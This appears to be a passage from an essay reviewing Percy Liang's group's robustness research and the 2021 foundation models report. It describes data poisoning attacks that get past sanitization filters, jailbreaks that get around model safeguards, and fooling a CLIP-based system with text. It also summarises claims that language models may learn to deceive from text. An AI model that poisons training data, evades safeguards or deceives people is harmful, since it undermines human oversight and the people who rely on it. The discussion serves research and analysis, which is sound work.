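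Steinhardt and colleagues began with an idealised defender who knows the true centre of each class. On two image tasks, telling 1 from 7 and dogs from fish, they added poison equal to 30% of the clean data. No attack they tried pushed the error above 4%, and the certified limits were 7% and 10%. Film reviews were much easier to attack. Adding 750 fake reviews to 25,000 real ones, or 3%, raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews contained almost 90,000 distinct words, many of them irrelevant to the verdict, which gave the attacker many ways to disguise the poison.

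A real defender has to estimate the centres from data that may already contain fake points. Under that condition, the 30% attack raised the error on 1s and 7s from 1% to 40%. The fake points pulled the estimated centre towards themselves, shifting the allowed region until it included them.

This is probably the most practical finding of the group's early security work, because most people would build a filter that learns from poisoned data. The certificates are less practical. They assume that the clean data resemble future data and that deleting outliers does little harm, computing them requires a clean dataset, and they don't cover the training of neural networks. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) continued the work from the attackers' side and presented attacks that defeat defenses that filter the training data.

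### Accuracy lost and partly regained

The group helped to explain why adversarial training can reduce accuracy on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the training raised accuracy under attack from 3.5% to 45.8% but cut accuracy on ordinary images from 95.2% to 87.3%. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) found in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* that the network still classified every training image correctly, attacked or not. It could therefore fit both kinds of image, and the problem was how it generalized to new ones.

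The researchers reproduced the effect in a problem simple enough to analyse. Almost all the inputs are whole numbers, and the right output for each is the number itself. An attacker can change an input slightly without changing the right output. A straight line fits the whole numbers well, but a robust model must be flat around each one, so it has to be a staircase. That shape is more complicated and takes more data to learn. With 40 examples, the staircase did worse on ordinary inputs, but the disadvantage disappeared with enough data. An Open Philanthropy award and the National Science Foundation funded this research.

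Unlabelled images should help if the shortage is of examples rather than labels. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) trained an ordinary classifier on the 50,000 labelled images in CIFAR-10 and used it to guess labels for 500,000 more. They then ran adversarial training on both sets. Liang's part in this project was credited to an Open Philanthropy award, as described earlier.

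The new model scored 62.5% against the strongest attack Carmon and colleagues tried, which changed each pixel value by up to 8/255. The best earlier method, trained without the extra images, scored 55.4% under a similar attack. Accuracy on unaltered images also rose, from 84.9% to 89.7%. On a set of photographed house numbers, Carmon and colleagues compared training with guessed labels to training with real ones, and the real labels added less than one percentage point.

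They also obtained certificates, using *randomized smoothing* instead of semidefinite programs. This method adds random noise to an image thousands of times and takes the model's most common answer. A small change to the image can't shift the proportions of the answers much, so a large enough majority in the sample guarantees the result with very high probability. The method certified 63.8% accuracy for changes of up to 2/255, compared with 58.6% without the unlabelled images. Those changes are about a thirteenth the size of the ones in the MNIST work, which gives some idea of how much harder photographs are than digits.

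Researchers are still working on the loss of ordinary accuracy. *Robust Alignment* (2026), an attempt to reconcile ordinary and adversarial accuracy, cites the group's work on the problem.

### Whether the methods scaled

Other methods eventually produced certificates for large image models. Lecuyer pointed out in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* that the early certified defences either could not handle large datasets or worked only for some types of model. Lecuyer's method, a forerunner of randomized smoothing, was the first certified defence to work on a network built for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

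By January 2026, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson had certified ImageNet classifiers with one to two billion parameters (*LipNeXt*, 2026). They built the network so that its output can never change by more than its input does. Its sensitivity is therefore known in advance, much as in the linear case, and they don't have to solve an optimisation problem for each image. At the largest attack size they highlight, certified accuracy was up to eight points higher than for earlier models of this type.

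That attack size is a total distance of 1 across the whole image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker could change one value completely, or change every value in a 224 by 224 colour image by about 0.003. The networks have grown enormously since 2018, but the guarantees still cover only very small changes. The guarantees may also be unstable, since *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports large differences between training runs that vary only in their random starting point.

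Defences without proofs have done no better. In *Position* (2025), Rando, Zhang and colleagues wrote that even the "toy" problem of robustness to small changes remains largely unsolved. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) found that the tests often have methodological flaws. Researchers are still combining the two approaches, as in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026). The field held its seventh verification contest this year, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026).

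Language models have no comparable certificate. Rando and colleagues see little hope of one while nobody can precisely define the attacks or the failures.

### The dispute over safety

Critics doubted early on that tiny pixel changes had much to do with real security. An attacker who wants to fool a camera can put a sticker on a road sign and has no reason to keep the change invisible. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) asked researchers who claim a security purpose to give at least one convincing scenario in which an attacker would face the limits their work assumes.

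Raghunathan and colleagues accepted part of this in their follow-up. They acknowledged that many successful attacks make visible changes, or reword a sentence without altering its meaning, and that no one had a good mathematical description of these attacks. But they replied that the small-change problem was unsolved even though it was well defined, and that its mathematics would be useful for harder versions. They also called guarantees against small changes "sufficient but not necessary" for robustness in the real world. Rando and colleagues consider them necessary but not sufficient, which seems closer to the truth, because a proof that covers changes of 0.1 per pixel doesn't cover an attack that uses a sticker.

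The link to misaligned AI is weaker still. A certificate assumes that someone knows the right answer for the original input and wants the model to keep giving it. A model with the wrong goal could behave badly on ordinary inputs, and a proof that its behaviour is stable would only show that it keeps behaving badly when those inputs change slightly.

Open Philanthropy nevertheless described its later grant to Tsipras as supporting adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety". The best argument for that view, which was also behind the gift to Boneh and Tramèr, is that safety requires people who look for a model's worst behaviour. Students can learn to do that on handwritten digits, which fits the Open Philanthropy grant's goal of training young researchers.

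The main disagreement is about whether the methods would work on systems that might do serious harm. Language models give the best evidence so far, and it is mixed. Liang picked an important problem in 2017, in that people now use *jailbreaks*, adversarial prompts that get around a model's safeguards, to obtain dangerous help. But the proofs need a limit on what the attacker may do and an exact definition of failure, whereas a jailbreak can contain any text and "harmful" has no exact definition. Gradients are also much less useful on text, and Rando and colleagues report that people still find more effective attacks than automated searches do.

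Florian Tramèr, whose doctoral work at Stanford Open Philanthropy had supported, is one of Rando's co-authors. Rando and his co-authors write that developers train models against known jailbreaks and add filters, but cannot measure how secure this makes them. This is the same cycle of defence and attack that certificates were supposed to end. Outsiders may also be slower to expose the failures this time, because attacking a large language model thoroughly takes far more computing power than attacking a digit classifier.

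## Measuring and reducing failures under distribution shift

Distribution shift can make models fail even when nobody is attacking them, and an average score can hide this. Suppose a model is right on 97% of the cases in a group that makes up 95% of the data, and on 60% of the cases in the remaining 5%. Its average accuracy is about 95%, even though it is wrong on 40% of the cases in the smaller group. If the same model is used where the two groups are equally common, its accuracy falls to 78.5%.

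*Worst-group accuracy* is a model's accuracy on the predefined group it handles worst, here 60%. Average accuracy can't fall below that level however the mix of groups changes, as long as the cases within each group stay similar. So worst-group accuracy is a little like the certificates for adversarial examples, in that it limits the damage from every shift of one kind but not from other kinds.

### Training for the worst group

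Ordinary training minimises a model's average loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. *Group distributionally robust optimization*, or group DRO, instead minimises the expected loss of the group with the largest loss:

$$\min_\theta \max_{g} \; \mathbf{E}_{(x,y) \sim P_g}[\ell(\theta; x, y)].$$

Here $\theta$ is the model, $P_g$ is the distribution of examples in group $g$, and $\ell$ is the loss on one example. This is a version of the minimax optimisation in Liang's 2015 proposal to the Future of Life Institute, and other researchers had already proposed it for groups. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) explains why it performs poorly on large neural networks and how to make it work.

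Their algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group. At each step it draws an example from some group and computes the loss $\ell$. It multiplies that group's weight by $\exp(\eta\,\ell)$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, and rescales all the weights to add up to 1. Then it adjusts the model to reduce the loss on the example, with a step proportional to the group's weight. If two groups start at 0.5 each, have losses of 0.1 and 2, and $\eta$ is 0.5, one update for each moves the weights to about 0.28 and 0.72. The model therefore learns mostly from the group with the highest loss, until another group's loss becomes higher. An earlier version trained only on the worst group at each step, which made training unstable. The gradual version takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

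Sagawa and colleagues tested it with a dataset called Waterbirds, which they made by pasting birds cut from photographs onto backgrounds of water or forest. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds were on water and 95% of the landbirds were on land. A model can therefore do well using only the background, which has a *spurious correlation* with the type of bird. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A 40% error rate in a group that size lowers average accuracy by about half a percentage point.

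| Training method on Waterbirds | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Group DRO | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Standard, strong regularization | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Group DRO, strong regularization | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Group DRO, strong regularization, adjusted for group size | 93.7% | 90.5% |

The second row is better than the first, but group DRO with the usual settings gave no improvement on a dataset of celebrity faces, where the task was to tell blond hair from dark. Both methods scored 41.1% on the worst group. This happened because a large network can memorise its training set. Once it classifies every training image correctly, the loss is close to zero in every group, and the algorithm has almost no error left to reduce in the worst one. The network has still learned the shortcut and has memorised the 56 exceptions.

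*Regularization* is anything that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. Sagawa and colleagues used a penalty on large weights, $\lambda \|\theta\|_2^2$, and raised $\lambda$ from its usual 0.0001 to 1. The network could then no longer memorise every training image, so it got some wrong. With standard training, those errors fell mostly on the rare birds, which is why regularization alone made results on the worst group so much worse. Group DRO prevented the errors from concentrating there. Stopping training early worked about as well as the penalty, with 86.0% accuracy on the worst group.

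Even with the penalty, accuracy in the smallest group fell by 15.4 points between training and test images, compared with 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's training loss (last row of the table), where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant they tuned. This term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the roughly 3,500 landbirds on land, so training gives the small group more weight than its training loss alone would. The adjustment lowered average accuracy by about three points.

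A much simpler method, sampling training examples equally often from every group, got most of the benefit on Waterbirds. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned all the methods more thoroughly, it reached 88.0% accuracy on the worst group, against 91.4% for group DRO and 63.7% for standard training. But it did not help on a language task in which the model had to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and the shortcut was to answer "contradiction" whenever a word like "never" appeared. On that task, equal sampling scored 64.8% on the worst group, slightly below standard training, and group DRO scored 77.7%.

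An Open Philanthropy award funded this work, and the Toyota Research Institute also contributed. The Open Philanthropy credit is stronger than most because it covers the whole project, not just Liang's share. Shiori Sagawa had a Stanford fellowship, and Pang Wei Koh had one from Facebook. Distribution shift was not among the four topics Liang listed for Open Philanthropy in 2017, so the grant's open agenda probably helped make the work possible.

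### What group DRO needs to know

Group DRO only protects groups that somebody has thought of and labelled. Sagawa and colleagues tested a mild version of this problem on the celebrity faces, where the shortcut was gender. Instead of gender labels, they gave the algorithm labels for wearing lipstick and for four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses. Worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 78.9%, still far above the 37.8% for standard training. But lipstick is a good stand-in for gender in these photographs, so we can't learn from this experiment what happens when nobody suspects the right shortcut. Failures of that kind are probably the ones to worry about most for AI safety.

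Several of the same researchers, including Liang, removed the need for group labels on the training data in *Just Train Twice* (2021). They trained a standard model, found the examples it got wrong, and trained a second model with more weight on those examples. The mistakes substitute for group labels because a model that relies on backgrounds will tend to misclassify waterbirds on land.

Other researchers found that they often didn't need to retrain most of the network. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) retrained only the final layer of a standard network, using a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from each group. This was competitive with group DRO on Waterbirds. In one test, a network trained without the rare groups scored 8.4% on its worst group, and retraining the last layer raised that to 66.5%. The network must already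 have been detecting much of what it needed to tell the classes apart, but its last layer was relying on the wrong features.

*Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) balanced only the classes, without using group labels, and got 92.6% accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds, a little above the best result for group DRO in 2019. But the Waterbirds validation images are split evenly between the two backgrounds within each class, so retraining the last layer on held-out images like these uses data in which the background doesn't predict the class. Real held-out data usually has the same skew as the training data.

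Researchers have confirmed that these methods are sensitive to their settings. In *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (2022), group DRO failed completely on the celebrity faces when the penalty was set to 1, the value that had worked on Waterbirds. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found that how researchers balance the groups, for example by discarding common examples or repeating rare ones, greatly affects worst-group accuracy but barely changes average accuracy.

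A method that does well on Waterbirds may not do well on other data. According to *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024), the best method on Waterbirds was the second-worst on another benchmark, NICO++, and scores on the two were negatively correlated. Researchers still use Waterbirds. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), for example, uses it to simulate a licensing scheme in which developers must give a regulator statistical evidence that their models don't rely on the background.

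### WILDS

Waterbirds is an artificial dataset made by pasting birds onto backgrounds, and Liang's group knew that a method that worked on it could still fail in a hospital. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets in which the shift arises naturally, assembled with specialists who had encountered these shifts in their own fields.

The table shows how models trained the standard way scored on familiar and unfamiliar data, and the best score on unfamiliar data from any of three special training methods. Each row has its own measure, so scores can be compared only within a row. PovertyMap's scores are correlations, and the rest are percentages.

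| Dataset | Task | What changes | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Best special method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Name the animal in a photo | Camera | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 |
| Camelyon17 | Find tumours in tissue | Hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | 68.4 |
| RxRx1 | Identify a genetic treatment from cell images | Batch of experiments | 39.8 | 29.9 | 28.4 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Predict a molecule's lab results | Type of molecule | 34.4 | 27.2 | 22.4 |
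| GlobalWheat | Find heads of wheat | Country | 63.3 | 49.6 | 47.9 |
| CivilComments | Detect toxic comments | Demographic group mentioned | 92.2 | 56.0 | 70.0 |
| FMoW | Classify land use by satellite | Year and region | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 |
| PovertyMap | Estimate wealth by satellite | Country | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Amazon | Predict a review's star rating | Reviewer | 71.9 | 53.8 | 53.3 |
| Py150 | Complete computer code | Code repository | 75.4 | 67.9 | 65.9 |

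For the comments and the reviews, "familiar" is an average score, and "unfamiliar" is the score for the worst-scoring group of comments or for a reviewer near the bottom of the range.

The tumour data come from five hospitals in the Netherlands, with ten slides of lymph node tissue from each. Koh and colleagues cut the slides into about 450,000 small patches, half of them with tumour in the centre, so random guessing would score 50%. They trained on patches from three of the hospitals. Accuracy was 93.2% on new patches from those three, 84.9% at a fourth and 70.3% at the fifth. Hospitals stain their slides differently, which is probably the main reason for the drop.

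Harder patches don't fully explain the low accuracy at the fifth hospital. When Koh and colleagues added just one of its ten slides to the training set, accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. Results there also varied a lot between training runs that differed only in their random starting point, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. Some models did well at the new hospital, but the data from the other four gave no reliable way to identify them. A hospital that bought such a system would have the same difficulty. Koh and colleagues chose the fifth hospital because its slides looked the most unusual, so a typical new hospital might see a smaller drop.

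The wildlife data contain about 203,000 photographs from 323 automatic cameras, and the model has to choose among 182 species. Lighting, vegetation, camera angle and the local mix of animals differ from place to place. On photographs from new cameras, average accuracy fell by only about four points, from 75.7% to 71.6%. The score in the table fell by 16 points because it gives every species equal weight, however rare. This is a real application with the problem described at the start of the section, since average accuracy fell only slightly while the model got much worse at identifying the rare species that conservationists care about most.

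Training methods designed to handle such shifts helped little. Besides group DRO, Koh and colleagues tried CORAL, which pushes a model to produce similar internal features for every hospital or camera, and IRM, which looks for features that support the same final classifier everywhere. Standard training was as good or better on eight of the ten datasets. CORAL gained less than two points on the wildlife photographs. The only large gain was on the comments, where group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 56% to 70%. Classifiers can learn to treat the mention of a religion, for example, as a sign of toxicity. This problem resembles Waterbirds because the groups are known and present in the training data. Group DRO helps much less when none of the training data came from the test hospital.

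These results are discouraging for the methods, but they don't show how often distribution shift causes harm, because Koh and colleagues kept datasets with large drops in performance and left out others. They left out recognising objects in driving scenes, for example, because performance didn't drop substantially across changes in weather, time and place. More specialised methods, which vary the colours of training slides, had also already closed the gap between hospitals on a version of the tumour data. Koh and colleagues kept those on a separate leaderboard because they wanted to compare general-purpose methods, which makes sense for research, though a hospital would use the colour method.

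Open Philanthropy and the National Science Foundation funded the project, and many other funders supported individual members of its 23-author team. The benchmark depended on data that outside specialists had already collected, often at great expense. Open Philanthropy's grant therefore paid for part of the work of selecting, cleaning and standardising the data, which is useful to fund because researchers rarely get much credit for it.

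### Fine-tuning and pretrained models

The main WILDS leaderboard doesn't allow outside training data, so that researchers can tell whether an improvement comes from a better method or from more data. By 2022 Liang's group was studying the opposite case, models trained mostly on data that other people had collected.

A pretrained network turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, and a final layer, called the head, turns the features into an answer. To adapt the network to a new task, one can train a new head and leave the features unchanged, or *fine-tune* the whole network. Fine-tuning usually gives better results on familiar data, and most people assumed it was better in general. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) found that fine-tuning can do worse than training only a new head when the data is unfamiliar, and explained why in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features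 and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*.

The explanation works even for a model with two inputs and one feature:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = v\,(b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2),$$

where $v$ is the head and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the pretrained weights. Suppose the right answer is $2x_1 + 2x_2$ and pretraining has set $b_1 = b_2 = 1$. These are perfect features, because the model only needs to learn $v = 2$. Now suppose $x_2$ is zero in all the training data for the new task. Training the head alone still finds $v = 2$, which is right everywhere.

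Fine-tuning changes the head and the features together. If $v$ starts at 0, gradient descent with very small steps ends with $v \approx 1.25$ and $b_1 \approx 1.60$. Their product is 2, so the model is right on all the training data. But $b_2$ is still 1, since no training example involved $x_2$. If an unfamiliar input has $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$, the model outputs 1.25 instead of 2. The head fits the features as fine-tuning changed them, but the features for unfamiliar inputs didn't change. Kumar and colleagues call this *feature distortion*, and proved a general version of it for two-layer linear networks.

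The remedy is to train the head first and then fine-tune everything. In the example, the head reaches 2 in the first stage, which brings the error to zero and leaves nothing for the second stage to change. Real features are never perfect, so the second stage still makes some improvements, but it changes the features less because it starts from a sensible head.

Kumar and colleagues tried all three methods on ten distribution shifts. In one, a model learned the category "bear" from black bears and sloth bears, then was tested on brown bears and polar bears.

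| Method | Average accuracy, familiar data | Average accuracy, unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune everything | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Train the head only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Train the head, then fine-tune everything | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The two-stage method scored almost ten points higher than ordinary fine-tuning on unfamiliar data and used about as much computing power. The difference was largest for models that learned from sketches and then had to classify other kinds of pictures, such as photographs and paintings. On that test, ordinary fine-tuning scored 55.5% and the two-stage method scored 80.7%. Measurements of the models' features also fitted the theory. In the test with the bears, ordinary fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images slightly farther than those of unfamiliar ones, and the two-stage method moved both about a twentieth as far.

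Fine-tuning was still better than training only the head when the new data closely resembled the old, or when the pretrained features were poor. With a weaker pretrained network, fine-tuning scored 71% on the unfamiliar animals, compared with 66% for the head-only method. The result therefore applies to good pretrained models, and Kumar and colleagues expected it to matter more as those models improved.

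Sagawa and colleagues had also started from pretrained networks in 2019, but only as a convenient starting point. In 2022 the robustness came from the pretrained network, and the main question was how to avoid damaging it. One of the networks was CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions from a private dataset. To understand robustness, a university group now had to understand models that companies had built from data it couldn't inspect. This gave Liang's group a technical reason to study foundation models in their own right, which Stanford's new centre for them had begun to do in 2021.

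Open Philanthropy and the National Science Foundation supported Liang's part of the work. Raghunathan still had her Open Philanthropy fellowship, and Ananya Kumar had a Stanford fellowship. The paper came out in February 2022, three months after Open Philanthropy renewed its support, and it isn't clear from the credit which grant funded the work. The counterfactual impact was probably modest. Kumar and colleagues mainly contributed the explanation, since practitioners already used the two-stage method as a rule of thumb and another team independently found that averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned models reduced the same problem.

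### Whether larger models have reduced the problem

If robustness comes from pretraining, bigger models trained on more data might solve the problem without special methods. Liang and several co-authors reported in 2021 that models that are more accurate on familiar data tend to be more accurate on unfamiliar data too, which supports this view. The best recent test is *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026), which tested 194 public models that match images with text, from 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, without fine-tuning.

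Larger models were better at ordinary image recognition, with a correlation of 0.68 between size and accuracy (1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none). The correlation between size and worst-group accuracy was 0.48 on the celebrity faces, which have one shortcut, and 0.05 on UrbanCars, which has two. Each UrbanCars picture shows a car on a city or country background next to an object such as a traffic light or a cow, and the model must identify the kind of car. Two models that scored 83.1% and 83.0% on ordinary images got 86.4% and 31.2% on their worst groups.

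Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size, and report that the larger ones scored 4.2 points lower on average on UrbanCars. I put little weight on that average, because the larger models did better in 12 of the comparisons and worse in 13. The safer conclusion is that size made no reliable difference.

The amount of training data was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.41 on UrbanCars. Sarridis and colleagues think careful data selection matters too, citing a 25-point gap between models trained on a curated dataset and models trained on an unfiltered one of similar size, but their results are mixed. A filtered and an unfiltered dataset of a billion samples each, drawn from the same source, produced the same average of 62.0% on UrbanCars, although the filtered one was far better on the celebrity faces. Models trained on different datasets often had different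 designs as well, which may explain part of the 25-point gap. All 194 models are far smaller than the leading language models, so the study doesn't show what happens at that scale.

Newer results on wildlife and satellite images are consistent with the problem having shrunk but not disappeared. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that CLIP did badly on WILDS images from wildlife cameras and satellites before fine-tuning, and substantially better afterward. A method that limits changes to the pretrained features got the best results on unfamiliar data. *WildIng* (2026) tested a model on wildlife photographs from places it hadn't been trained on, and the model identified about 50% of the animals correctly on one test set and 40% on another.

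The evidence from hospitals is the most worrying, since these models might help to diagnose cancer. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) examined ten large models pretrained on tissue images. All ten strongly encoded which medical centre an image came from, and the centre was easier to predict from their features than the type of cancer was. When the models confused two cancers, it was often because the images came from the same centre. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) describes a later analysis of 20 such models, in which those with more training data were generally more robust (a correlation of 0.69), but none was fully robust. Correcting both the stains and the features didn't remove the drop in performance between centres.

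## The Center for Research on Foundation Models and its 2021 report

In two interviews, Liang has described GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, as the turning point in the group's move to foundation models. Users could get it to do a new task by describing the task in a prompt, with no further training. This ability, called *in-context learning*, surprised researchers because nobody had trained the model for it.

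Liang had spent years showing that models with superhuman test scores failed on unfamiliar inputs. In Imbue's *Percy Liang, Stanford* (2024), he recalled that he could have gone on breaking such systems "in all sorts of different ways", but decided that it mattered more to understand the models, find uses for them and study their effects on society. In the CS224U Podcast's *Podcast episode* (2022), he told his Stanford colleague Chris Potts that he had been drawn in with some reluctance, and that BERT, Google's 2018 language model, would not have led him to start a centre.

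He still worried about safety, and told Potts that years of work on adversarial examples had left him very pessimistic about complete guarantees for large models. He also wondered how far developers could get by correcting a model each time it misbehaved, since it might then misbehave in another way.

### Founding the centre

The idea for the centre began when Liang asked another Stanford professor, Chris Ré, why they shouldn't train a GPT-3 at Stanford. They took the question to Fei-Fei Li, Chris Manning and others at the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), where people were already asking what a university could contribute to a field that companies were driving. The group concluded that copying GPT-3 would be impressive but not enough.

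An informal community began meeting in March 2021, and HAI launched the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) that August, with Liang as director. Stanford HAI's *Introducing the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM)* (2021) gives its size as more than 175 researchers from at least ten departments. Presumably few worked for the centre full time. Liang described it as initially a way for people already interested in these models to share experience and find collaborators, including lawyers, economists and medical researchers.

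By 2022 Liang had divided the centre's work into three parts: evaluating and documenting models, improving the technology, and applying it with other departments. The centre also wanted to give outsiders open tools for training models, because companies held most of the necessary computing power and expertise. Liang hoped to reach models with about 20 billion parameters, roughly a ninth of GPT-3's size, which he thought was large enough for studying abilities that small models lack. He didn't expect to compete with OpenAI or Google.

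As of July 2022, the centre's funders were Google, Microsoft and the McGovern Foundation. Stanford did not state the centre's budget or source of computing power in its launch announcement, so it is unclear how much of either came from the university or from companies.

Google and Microsoft had a stake in the models that the centre planned to evaluate. Potts raised the general problem with Liang that technology companies fund university researchers and hire their students. Liang replied that the centre would handle flaws as security researchers do, by telling the company first and publishing them if it refused to fix them. That is a reasonable policy, but Liang spoke of a serious conflict with a company as still to come, so nobody yet knew whether the centre would follow the policy when doing so would hurt a funder.

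Open Philanthropy was not among the centre's listed funders, and none of its five awards for Liang's work was for founding or running the centre. The 2017 grant ran until July 2021, so it may have paid for some of the time Liang and his students spent on the centre's first report. The clearest case of Open Philanthropy funding one of the centre's projects came in April 2023, when it paid for the additional engineer on HELM.

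### Who wrote the report

The centre launched with *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), a 212-page report by more than 100 people. Liang conceived the report and led the writing with Rishi Bommasani, its first author.

Many of the group's robustness researchers contributed to the report. Shiori Sagawa, Pang Wei Koh, Ananya Kumar, Sang Michael Xie and Tatsunori Hashimoto, who had all worked with Liang on adversarial examples or distribution shift, wrote the robustness chapter with two others. Kumar, Xie and Hashimoto also worked on the theory chapter with Aditi Raghunathan. Fereshte Khani, who had built the parser that abstains when its answer is uncertain, was also an author. Jacob Steinhardt gave feedback and later wrote a commentary, but wasn't an author.

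Writing part of a chapter is a small commitment, so the author list alone doesn't show that these people changed their research. Kumar's work on fine-tuning is better evidence of a change, because it was about large pretrained models.

### Emergence and homogenization

Bommasani and colleagues explained the importance of foundation models with two ideas. *Emergence* means that a system's behaviour arises from training instead of explicit design. *Homogenization* means that many applications come to depend on the same methods or models. They wrote that both had increased in three steps.

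| Approach | What emerges from training | What applications share |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning, from the 1990s | How to do the task | The learning algorithm |
| Deep learning, from about 2010 | Which features of the input to use | The design of the network |
| Foundation models, from about 2018 | Abilities such as in-context learning | The model itself |

The last step became possible because developers no longer needed people to label the training data. BERT, for example, learned by filling in missing words in ordinary sentences. By 2021 almost all of the best language systems were adaptations of a few models such as BERT, so an improvement to one of those models could quickly benefit the whole field.

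Defects spread in the same way. Suppose a company builds a face recognition system on CLIP, OpenAI's model of images and captions. CLIP's features respond to writing in a picture as well as to the objects shown. Face recognition doesn't need this sensitivity to writing, but the new system inherits it, so someone might evade the system by wearing clothes with text on them. The company may not suspect this because it didn't train CLIP. Emergence makes the problem worse, since even the people who trained a model may not know what it has learned.

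Shared defects can do harm even if they don't raise the average error rate. Suppose five employers each use screening software that wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants. If the errors are independent, only one good applicant in 100,000 is rejected by all five. If the programs make identical mistakes because they use the same model, one in ten is rejected by all five.

Real systems fall somewhere between these extremes. The experiments in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) suggest that different systems are more likely to fail the same people when they share training data. In May 2026 Bommasani, Liang and three colleagues reported racial bias and "systemic rejection" in what Stanford HAI called the first large-scale study of hiring algorithms in actual use. *Risks of AI Foundation Models in Education* (2021) extends the concern to schools, where reliance on a few models could spread the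 same teaching methods and ideas about learning.

Homogenization can also help, because applications built on a foundation model that resists attack could inherit some of that resistance. Bommasani and colleagues compared foundation models to operating systems. An operating system is an attractive target because so many programs depend on it, but its maker can spend far more on security than the developer of any one application can. Whether homogenization does more good than harm therefore depends on whether providers can find and fix defects, and in 2021 the methods for doing so were poor.

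### The chapters on robustness and AI safety

The robustness chapter presents pretraining on broad data as a promising general way to handle distribution shift. Its main evidence is a comparison between CLIP and a standard image classifier. Both scored 76% on the ImageNet photographs, but CLIP scored 6 points higher on a newer version of the test and 35 points higher on sketches of the same kinds of objects. Most methods designed to improve robustness had made little difference on such tests.

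Xie and his co-authors did not think pretraining would solve the whole problem. They expected models to keep relying on spurious correlations, and wrote that larger models alone would not fix this. That was a good forecast, since Sarridis and colleagues found in 2026 that model size was only weakly related to worst-group accuracy. Xie and his co-authors also expected models to do poorly when facts change after training or when new data differ too much from the training data, as with CLIP on satellite images. The security chapter gave less reason for optimism about deliberate attacks, against which scale had so far brought little improvement.

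Four other researchers wrote the chapter on AI safety and alignment. They thought current models might be far from posing catastrophic risks, but argued that the models' generality gave safety researchers something new to study. Much of the earlier work concerned systems trained to pursue a reward. A language model is trained only to predict text, but a lot of text records people pursuing goals, such as trying to persuade someone. To predict it well, a model may learn to act in goal-directed ways that nobody asked for, and may learn to deceive from the same data.

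The chapter also explains why it is hard to rule out a dangerous ability. GPT-3 was much better at addition when users put commas in the numbers. A tester who left out the commas would have underestimated the model, and nobody can try every possible prompt.

The report describes two ways in which more advanced models might contribute to a catastrophe. If power grids, weapons and financial systems all used the same model, one unfamiliar situation could make them all fail at once, along with their backups. Institutions might also use powerful models to maximise something easy to measure, such as profit or GDP, at the expense of what people value.

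The argument about correlated failures is the best link between Liang's earlier research and the new programme. A robustness failure in one hospital's classifier is a local problem, but the same failure in a model that thousands of organisations use could be a disaster. The safety chapter takes up only about four of the report's pages, however, and safety was one of several concerns for the centre, including inequality, the environment and law.

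### Critics of the name and the programme

The name "foundation models" caused an argument almost immediately. At the centre's first workshop, in August 2021, the Berkeley computer vision researcher Jitendra Malik called the models "castles in the air". Malik (2021), in *Response on "Foundation Models"*, wrote that he liked the idea of training large general models and then adapting them, and that his own laboratory had helped pioneer it. But he objected to the suggestion that language models could be the basis for all AI research. He thought that broad intelligence depends on perceiving and acting in a physical world, which these models didn't do. He also wanted universities to pursue a range of approaches, because in his experience the field tends to overinvest in whatever currently works.

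In *Has AI found a new Foundation?*, Marcus and Davis (2021) were harsher. They argued that people can build a web browser because the operating system underneath it works almost perfectly, and they saw no such reliability in GPT-3. When they gave GPT-3 a story about someone who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, it wrote that the person drinks the mixture and dies. They complained that the Stanford researchers predicted uses in surgery, law and education without explaining how to make the models reliable enough. They also thought the report neglected linguistics, psychology and other kinds of machine learning.

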